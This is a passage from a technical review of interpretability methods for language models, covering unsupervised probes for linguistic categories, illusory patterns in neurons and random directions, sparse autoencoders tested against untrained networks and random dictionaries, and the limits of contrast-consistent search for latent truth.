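The results for language models vary a lot between tasks. The table gives F1 scores, and its last row uses only the large BERT's fixed word vectors, without context.

| Model | Named entities | Constituents | Dependencies | Semantic roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 50 | 30 | 29 | 24 |
| BERT, base | 49 | 38 | 19 | 25 |
| BERT, large | 50 | 35 | 19 | 24 |
| Multilingual BERT | 37 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
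| ALBERT, large | 44 | 32 | 29 | 28 |
| Word vectors only | 26 | 34 | 11 | 26 |

On a measure corrected for chance, the word vectors score close to zero on every task. They score about as well as the large BERT by F1 on constituents and semantic roles, but mostly because a probe that puts nearly everything in one subclass gets high recall, which raises its F1.

Word vectors are a weak baseline, though. On constituents, dependencies and semantic roles, the probe on word vectors got only 46% to 50% of the yes-or-no answers right, no better than guessing. A probe that cannot do the task is unlikely to form useful subclasses, so its failure does not rule out word identity as the source of the categories. The comparison is fairer on named entities, where the probe got 74% right. Michael and colleagues did not run an untrained model for comparison.

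### People in ELMo, dates in BERT

People were the clearest category. ELMo's subclasses matched the standard label for people with an F1 of 81, although the training labels never distinguished people from other entities. BERT-large scored only 48 on people because it grouped them with places and nationalities, but it did better than ELMo on dates (70 against 38), percentages (60 against 28) and organisations (54 against 35).

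Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT may have more trouble with people because it splits rare names into pieces. Another possible reason is that the version of BERT they used, unlike ELMo, ignores capital letters.

BERT may still encode information about people despite its low score, since the probe trained on all the entity types reached 87 overall with the same model. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) found a similar gap in newer models. The main clusters in their hidden states separated positive from negative emotions, but supervised linear probes recovered much of a 28-way classification.

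Events, laws and languages all scored 3 or less in both models. Michael and colleagues think telling them apart may take more knowledge of the world. But these labels are also rare in the data, and reserving a subclass for a few examples would do little to reduce the loss.

### Whether another run finds the same categories

Michael and colleagues trained each probe five times and kept the one whose subclasses agreed best, on average, with those of the other four. They report low variance and that the trends they describe held in all five runs. This makes it unlikely that ELMo's category of people is an accident of one random start. But all five probes had the same design, loss and training data, so any bias from these would recur in every run.

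Research on sparse autoencoders suggests how to treat categories that do not recur. These networks learn, without labels, to rebuild each hidden state from a few "features" out of a large set. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of the features of one large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B were shared across random seeds. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and compared stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

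Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the vector space in every run, so they were not just noise, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. Likewise, a subclass that appears in only one run of latent subclass learning might reflect real variation in the model's vectors, but there would be no reason to think that its exact boundaries are part of the model's structure.

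### Small and large numbers

The standard annotation separates cardinal numbers ("seven") from ordinals ("seventh"). ELMo and BERT both group ordinals with cardinals up to about seven and put larger cardinals elsewhere. Michael and colleagues present this as a distinction the annotation lacks.

The boundary could also follow spelling rather than size. News text, which makes up part of the data, usually spells out small numbers such as "seven" and writes large ones such as "1,200" in digits. Ordinals such as "first" are also written as words. Training the probe on both "7" and "seven", and on both "400" and "four hundred", would show which of the two the boundary follows.

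Even a boundary that follows size may come from the probe. If the vectors change smoothly as numbers grow, the loss still rewards the probe for using more subclasses, so it may cut the scale at a point that leaves plenty of examples on each side. In *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* (2022), Ohl, Mattei and colleagues show that a sharp boundary in the wrong place can have the same mutual information as one between two natural groups, provided it divides the data evenly. *Demystifying Information-Theoretic Clustering* (2013) found that, with enough data, an equal split scores higher than the natural one. If the boundary near seven moved when the researcher added more large numbers to the training data, it would be an artefact of how common the numbers were.

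Later work makes it plausible that models represent a number's size, but not that they have a boundary at seven. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), the logarithm of a number's size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between hidden states, while the number of digits explained only 8% to 15%. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue instead that models represent each digit separately. If models do represent size on a smooth scale, a probe with subclasses could split that scale at an arbitrary point.

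Changing the model's internal state would provide stronger evidence. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) reports that pushing hidden states along a direction for numerical value affected the numbers models produced. A similar push would support a category of small numbers only if the model's behaviour changed abruptly at the category's boundary.

### Splits that linguists might accept

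The subclasses for semantic roles are finer than the standard labels, which number a verb's main arguments. ARG0 is usually the one who acts, and ARG1 is usually the thing acted on. With the large BERT, the effective number of subclasses was 18.7, compared with 8.7 for the standard labels. ARG1 had 50% precision but only 9% recall because the probe scattered it over many subclasses. Michael and colleagues find this reasonable because the numbered roles mean different things for different verbs.

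But ARG0 and ARG1 are also very common labels, and a loss that favours evenly used subclasses will tend to split common labels. This effect may be strong in coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The standard annotation has only one kind of "yes", yet the probe effectively used 15.6 subclasses with the large BERT. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign of fine-grained structure, but the loss favours splitting whether or not such structure exists, so the number of subclasses is not evidence for it. Each split needs its own evidence, such as whether it matches existing classifications of verbs by meaning.

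Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, provide better examples of both artefacts and discoveries. For coarse supervision, they used dependency trees without the names of the relations. They trained a linear map so that the squared distance between two words matched the number of links between them in the tree. Then they subtracted each dependent's mapped vector from its head's and plotted the differences for eleven languages.

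The clusters largely matched standard relations such as subject and object. Some of the mismatches reflected word order. For instance, adjectives before a noun fell into a different cluster from adjectives after it, and "the" at the start of a sentence fell into a different cluster from "the" elsewhere. Most linguists would not count these as different relations.

Negation is a more convincing discovery. Words for "not" in English, Farsi and Chinese formed one cluster, separate from other adverbs, although the annotation gave all of these words the same label. The cluster spans three scripts, so shared spelling cannot explain it, and an earlier version of the annotation scheme had a separate label for negation. In an untrained network, by contrast, many clusters consisted of a single word, such as "for" or the French "pour".

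But Chi and colleagues judged the clusters by eye in plots made with t-SNE, which emphasises small local groups. When they plotted the same kind of vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, they saw no significant trends. Scoring how well the groups match across languages, using the vectors before plotting, would show whether the negation cluster depends on the choice of plot.

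## Convincing patterns in random directions and untrained models

Chi and colleagues recognised their negation cluster by looking at a plot. Researchers often interpret part of a network in a similar way, by reading the texts to which it responds most strongly and looking for something they share. This takes no labels, but people are good at finding patterns, so the method needs a control. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) provided one in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by also giving readers sentences picked out by random directions.

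### One neuron with three meanings

They ran the smaller BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and a set of novels. For each sentence they kept only the final-layer hidden state of the marker that BERT places at the start of its input, which researchers often use to represent the whole sentence. They call each of the 768 numbers in this vector a "neuron".

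To interpret a neuron, they sorted the sentences in a collection by that number and read the top ten. For neuron 221, the result depended on the collection:

| Collection | What the top sentences have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | They ask what a song means | A question about a Johnny Cash song |
| Wikipedia passages | They open with a date and report an event | A pilot rams a German bomber in 1940 |
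| Novels | A character takes out an object | Someone pulls a walkie-talkie from a coat |

A researcher who had only the Quora questions could reasonably have concluded that neuron 221 detects questions about songs.

The same procedure works for any direction. For a random vector v, the inner product of v with a sentence's vector measures how far the sentence lies in that direction, and the researcher reads the ten sentences with the highest values. A neuron is the special case where v has a one in a single position and zeros elsewhere.

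Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set was top-scoring or randomly drawn. The last column gives the average number of sentences, out of ten, that fitted the pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons (25) | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
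| Random directions (33) | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random draws (29) | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The annotators seldom agreed on a pattern in randomly drawn sentences, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But random directions did as well as neurons, so finding a pattern is no reason to think that a particular neuron has its own meaning. The same caution applies to the clusters that Dalvi and colleagues' annotators judged meaningful. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, notes that Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

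Bolukbasi and colleagues also report that a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. This average may rest on only a handful of neurons, because the 25 appear to be sets of sentences, not neurons whose sentences annotators read in all four collections. The counts for the separate collections add up to 25. The comparison with random directions does not have this problem.

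### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences in a collection form clusters, and some cluster lies furthest along any direction. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and one collection had questions about songs around (5, 1) and questions about recipes around (1, 5). In the arbitrary direction (0.8, 0.6), the song questions score about 4.6 and the recipe questions about 3.8, so the ten highest-scoring questions are all about songs. In a second collection, with sentences about battles around (2, 4) and sentences about villages around (3, −2), the battle sentences score about 4.0 and the village sentences about 1.2, so the same direction now seems to represent battles.

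Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A **local** concept is a cluster. Sentences about mathematics lie near one another, but no direction leads to more and more of them.
- A **dataset-level** concept has a direction, but only within the region that one collection occupies.
- A **global** concept has a direction that leads to more mathematics from any starting point.

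Only a global concept justifies the usual reading of a neuron as a detector. The test for global concepts was to split each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's value and count how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. Five numbers in random order rise or fall steadily 1.7% of the time (2 orders out of 120). Within single collections, the counts rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs. Only 1.6% of pairs had counts that rose steadily in all four collections or fell steadily in all four. That is still far more than the roughly 0.06% expected if the collections were unrelated, so BERT does have some global directions, but a trend found in one collection seldom holds in all the others.

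The top-ten lists mostly seem to reflect local concepts. When annotators saw a pattern, the distances among the ten sentences looked more like the distances between a sentence and its nearest neighbours. The overlap between these two distributions averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are small, so local clusters may not fully explain the patterns.

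Unusual sentences also appear on many lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. This helps explain why several neurons seemed to detect nested quotation marks. Leaving out the most distant 10% did not remove the illusion, so outliers are not its main cause.

They advise testing an interpretation on several collections. This would have exposed the mistake about neuron 221, but it cannot show whether a pattern that holds across them comes from BERT's training.

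### Sparse autoencoders

In these experiments, the researcher picks a direction and then looks for its meaning. The sparse autoencoders from the previous section instead learn a large set of directions from the hidden states. Researchers use them because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a vision model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time.

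A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It turns a hidden state x into a long list of feature activations z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

z = f(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>dec</sub>

The function f sets negative values to zero. Each feature therefore has two directions. Its row of W<sub>enc</sub> determines when the feature is active, and its column of W<sub>dec</sub> is what the feature adds to the rebuilt vector. Training minimises

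loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> |z<sub>j</sub>|

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises activations. Suppose x is (2, 1) and the output directions, all of length one, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.894, 0.447). The first two directions rebuild x with activations of 2 and 1, for a penalty of 3λ. The third rebuilds x alone with an activation of 2.24, for a penalty of 2.24λ, so training favours the single feature. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations.

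Neither term of the loss measures whether the features are meaningful. Researchers hope that the way of rebuilding hidden states with the lowest loss uses the same features as the model does. Since the true features are unknown, researchers judge the learned features by other measures, such as how accurately they rebuild hidden states and whether a language model can describe what activates each one.

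### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran such measures on untrained networks. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate autoencoders on five versions of each model:

1. The ordinary trained model.
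2. A model in which random numbers replace all the weights. The numbers in each weight matrix have the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
3. The same, except that the model keeps its trained token embeddings, the fixed vectors with which it starts.
4. The model as it was before its first training step.
5. A control that keeps the trained weights but replaces every token's starting vector with fresh noise, so that "cat" gets a different vector each time it occurs.

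For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 read the texts that most activated each feature and wrote a description of it. The same model was then given texts with certain tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature. Guessing scores 0.5 on their measure, and perfect judgement scores 1.

In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random networks overlapped from layer to layer, while the control scored close to chance. The random networks did relatively worse in the smallest model. On measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed hidden states, the random networks were also generally closer to the trained model than to the control. This comparison slightly favors the random networks, because the control's hidden states contain no information about the text. But the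 overlap in description scores does not depend on the control, and it seriously weakens such scores as evidence of what a model has learned.

This result is much worse for the method than the earlier results on trees, where an untrained network usually scored far below a trained one. The results differ because a feature can score well by detecting a single word, while a tree requires relations between words.

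### What passes through an untrained network

Individual words survive random weights quite well. Suppose that a few active features z produce the input through a matrix D, so that x = Dz. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

x′ = Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the list of active features is the same, so an autoencoder that could find z in the input may also find it in the output. A real network also has nonlinear steps, but the word "trainers" still starts from the same vector each time, and a random network will tend to turn it into similar hidden states. The control removes this consistency, which is why its features are so hard to describe even though it keeps the trained weights.

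Random networks may also make their input look sparser than it was. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and standard word vectors through a small random network, and autoencoders could then reconstruct the outputs with less activity than the original inputs required, even when those inputs were random noise. They did not determine which of the two effects matters more in the Pythia models.

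The sampled features show what the scores do not capture. In the largest Pythia model before training, one feature was active on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and Asics shoes. In a version with random weights, another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described this second feature as nouns for individuals or entities that have authority over something, although the feature responds to a fragment of spelling rather than a concept.

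### Measures that do separate them

If features of random networks mostly detect single tokens, they should activate on fewer different tokens than features of trained networks do. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens. A feature active only on "trainers" has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

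High entropy is informative only when combined with a high description score, that is, when a feature is active on many different words and a description still predicts which ones. Some features of the trained models had both. The control's features also had high entropy, but they were active on all sorts of tokens for no describable reason. In the random models, the more tokens a feature was active on, the worse its description worked.

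The kind of data also matters. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, in which autoencoders extracted meaningful structure much better from trained models than from random ones. In text, detecting a rare word is often enough to detect a concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork does not correspond to any one symbol in the game record. Heap and colleagues also note that description scores did separate trained from random networks in Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, consistent with their own results for small models.

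### Random dictionaries for a trained model

The other control keeps the trained model and makes the autoencoder random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) begins with artificial data whose true features are known. The data has 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and some features are much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance in the data. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

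They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had random output directions that training could not change. The second had fixed random input directions, so training could change only the threshold at which each feature became active and what the feature added to the output. In the third, training could change the output directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

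The table gives results for one type of autoencoder. The second column of scores is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single most relevant feature to detect a concept such as a person's profession, where guessing gives 0.50. The third column scores attempts to change one fact while leaving others intact, such as editing features of "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still gives its language as French.

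| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept from one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Output directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random output directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random input directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of features also worked nearly as well when the output directions stayed near their random starting values (0.88) as they did with full training (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" trained autoencoders, but that is too strong as a general summary. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, full training explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing, even though each version had only three runs.

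The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. One random dictionary for Llama explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at identifying concepts, but it still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained dictionary. The 0.55 for random output directions in the table is therefore close to failure, while the 0.73 is a real match.

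The version that scored 0.73 is also the least random of the three. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 to a learned direction, whereas two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could therefore point these features partly at real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the possible cosine to a learned direction from about 0.6 to about 0.3. Editing fell only to 0.68 and concept detection to 0.64, so much of the performance does not require close alignment with any learned direction.

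A random dictionary can do this well partly because it is so large. Among 73,728 features, some will correlate with sentiment or profession by chance. The features are also computed from a trained model's hidden states, where related texts already lie close together, as they did for Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions. Good scores for a random dictionary are therefore evidence against treating its features as the model's own units, but the model may still have learned a great deal. Testing whether it has requires a comparison with an untrained network.

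### Replies from people who use autoencoders

*autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early blog post by researchers developing sparse autoencoders, reports that learned features were easier to describe than random directions or individual neurons. The post also tests whether this advantage comes only from the threshold that the autoencoder learns for each feature, which removes weak, noisy activations. The learned features were still significantly better without the threshold.

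This can be reconciled with the newer results. When Korznikov and colleagues made the input directions random, only about 30% of features had description scores above 0.7, while fully trained features averaged 0.90. The versions with random or nearly random output directions still learned when each feature should be active. Evidently, most features are easy to describe only if what they respond to is learned, but what they add to the rebuilt vector can stay close to random.

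*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) compared 100 random features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model, with 100 random neurons. The features were significantly more interpretable and more specific. This is a reason to prefer features to neurons, but it does not show how either would compare with an untrained model.

Neither of the critical studies concludes that autoencoders are useless. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders. They propose training the random baselines with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap on each measure.

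### The return to single neurons

In late 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. They use "neuron" differently from Bolukbasi and colleagues, to mean an internal unit of the MLP, a small network that each layer of a language model contains besides attention. Each unit computes a single number from a token's vector, then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the token's hidden state. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so the units are natural parts of the computation in a way that the 768 coordinates of BERT's hidden state are not. So even though random directions did as well as coordinates in BERT, we can't infer how they would compare with MLP neurons.

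Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the audits preliminary and warns that the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing. The essay compares this result with a 2023 OpenAI project that found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but the two projects used different models, tools and standards. A more useful comparison would be the share of random directions that the same auditors, using the same rules, would judge to have one main job.

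The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), does include random-direction baselines in its analysis of what neurons compute in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised sub-networks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That accuracy is less impressive because, as discussed earlier, features with nearly random output directions scored 0.88 on a similar test.

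Two of their other tests are harder for a spurious pattern to pass. They used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. An interpretation that held only for one collection, like the song questions for neuron 221, would probably not produce such text. They also switched neurons off and replaced their activations with ones predicted from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions work best for strong activations, which the model also depends on most.

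*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also found that the range of activations matters. Over a broad range, neurons respond to several concepts, but their strongest activations can be as specific as the features of a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but imitates an MLP. The transcoder features did better on very fine distinctions, such as particular pairs of words. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's behaviour can be explained with as few neurons as autoencoder features.

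It is unclear how far the results extend to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the share in the Gemma 3 family was still between 21.5% and 37.9%, compared with 7.8% in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. The largest Gemma 3 model also needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. On the choice of texts, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour in situations outside the training data.

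Shone and Dunlap (2026) answer the interpretability illusion more directly in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They look at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the hidden state. A neuron always adds the same vector, apart from its size and sign, so the vector's meaning cannot depend on the text collection in the way a top-ten list does. In Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, one neuron adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which would look like two unrelated topics to a reader of the activating texts.

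They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. As with Cammarata's 90%, we can't tell how much of this result is specific to neurons without judging random vectors by the same rules. What counts as one concept is also open to dispute, since a password-cracking tool and a Gospel author share little besides the name "John", much as "Tony Stark" and "Starkville" share only a string. But the "Stark" feature responded to a string already in the text, whereas a neuron that adds "John" before the name appears is helping to recall a fact, which an untrained network could not do.

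*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) included an explicit random baseline. It trained MLPs on artificial data made up of 25 clusters and used the weights to measure whether each neuron had specialised in one cluster. When the researchers randomised the directions of the neurons' weights but kept their sizes, effectively no neurons met the same standard. The specialisation in these networks therefore came from training, but the test didn't require anyone to interpret text, which is where the illusion of a pattern arises.

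For language models, keyword search is another useful baseline, because even an untrained network contains single-word detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text without using labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or for similar text, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

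## Searching for truth by logical consistency alone

A researcher can check an induced tree against a treebank, but there may be no reference for what a model represents as true. A model might learn things that people do not know, or repeat a common misconception that its hidden states represent as false. Human labels could then be wrong in the cases that matter. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a probe for truth that uses no labels. CCS relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. They argued that few other features are likely to be consistent in this way.

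### How contrast-consistent search works

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, called a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record the hidden state of the last token in each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector.
4. Train a linear probe to turn each vector into a probability that the text is true.
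5. To answer a question, average the probability of the "Yes" text and one minus the probability of the "No" text. Above 0.5, the answer is "yes".

Step 3 matters because the most obvious difference between the two texts is their last word. A probe that gave a probability of 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would be perfectly consistent, but its output would not depend on any fact about cats. Subtracting the averages removes the part of this difference that is the same for every question.

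In step 4, training minimises the sum of two terms. With p<sup>+</sup> for the probability of the "Yes" text and p<sup>−</sup> for that of the "No" text, they are

consistency = [ p<sup>+</sup> − (1 − p<sup>−</sup>) ]²

confidence = min( p<sup>+</sup>, p<sup>−</sup> )²

| Pair | p<sup>+</sup> | p<sup>−</sup> | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, "yes" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
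| Consistent, "no" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inconsistent, both true | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The confidence term is there to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would be consistent but useless.

The first two rows have the same loss, so the loss can't distinguish a probe that gets every question right from one that gets every question wrong. Burns and colleagues scored both readings of each probe against the labels and kept the better one. This uses very little supervision, but it slightly favours CCS when the probe is weak. On 400 balanced test questions, the number they used for most datasets, random guesses scored this way would average about 52%.

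### Accuracy compared with prompting

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with prompting the model for answers on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, inference and common sense. They adjusted the model's answers so that each option came up half the time, which raised prompting accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and leaves out a sixth model, T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets.

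| Model | Prompting, adjusted | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS beats prompting by four points on average, but most of the gain comes from T5. Without T5, the difference is 1.9 points. CCS is also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The supervised probe shows that CCS misses a good deal of the information the hidden states contain about the answers.

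Burns and colleagues tested the goal more directly by checking whether CCS still works when the model's own answers get worse. They put a list of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. It is unclear whether the wrong answers misled UnifiedQA, because a list of correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

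CCS also transferred between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so it had not merely learned the quirks of one dataset. But these results measure agreement with known answers, and many features other than truth could produce that agreement.

### Any yes-or-no property fits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Their first theorem is that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe detects that property and has zero loss.

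A probe could track whether a question mentions an animal. For "Are cats mammals?", it would give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text. For "Is Paris in Italy?", it would give 0 and 1. For "Are spiders insects?", it would give 1 and 0 again, although the correct answer is no. The two probabilities in every pair add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The same argument works for every way of dividing the questions into two groups, and for 1,000 questions there are 2<sup>1000</sup> ways.

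The second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, as they do in practice. Any such probe can be turned into a detector for any other property without changing its loss. The conversion replaces both probabilities with one minus their value on each question where the probe and the property disagree, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum moves from 0.1 above one to 0.1 below it, but the loss squares this difference, so the sign doesn't matter. The theorem requires a small correction to the confidence term, because the original version penalises a pair close to 1 and 1 but not a pair close to 0 and 0. Farquhar and colleagues also used the corrected version in their experiments.

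The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training will find them. CCS normally uses a linear probe, which cannot compute every property of a question from its hidden states. This restriction rules out fewer labellings when the dataset is small. With 1,000 pairs and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 2 7B, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling that has equally many yeses and noes, though a probe fitted to an arbitrary labelling would fail on new questions. The probe CCS finds therefore depends on what is most prominent in the hidden states and on details of training. That probe may well track truth, but the logic of negation gives no reason to expect it to.

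Burns and colleagues' own results support this. They also tried a method without a consistency term. It subtracts one vector in each pair from the other and takes the direction in which the differences vary most (their top principal component). This method scored 70.1%, only 1.1 points below CCS.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether a prominent but irrelevant feature could displace the right answer. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy in classifying the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews with 100% accuracy.

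Real datasets are unlikely to contain such a feature, so the next experiment inserted an opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and were close to chance at predicting the review's sentiment. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model with additional training in following instructions, and became clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

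The prompt ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether that last word matches the one attributed to Alice, which is a simpler explanation than the probe having found Alice's beliefs. In either case, the probe has not found the sentiment of the review.

In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question. The examples in the prompt showed that she dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers on texts about companies and gave correct answers on all other texts. Other unsupervised methods were mostly accurate on both kinds of text.

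Later results were milder and show that the size of this weakness depends on the model. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to reproduce the company experiment on three other models and found high accuracy throughout. With Mistral 7B, Alice's stated opinion still reduced most CCS probes to about chance accuracy on the reviews, but only a few of them tracked her opinion.

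### Negation and common belief

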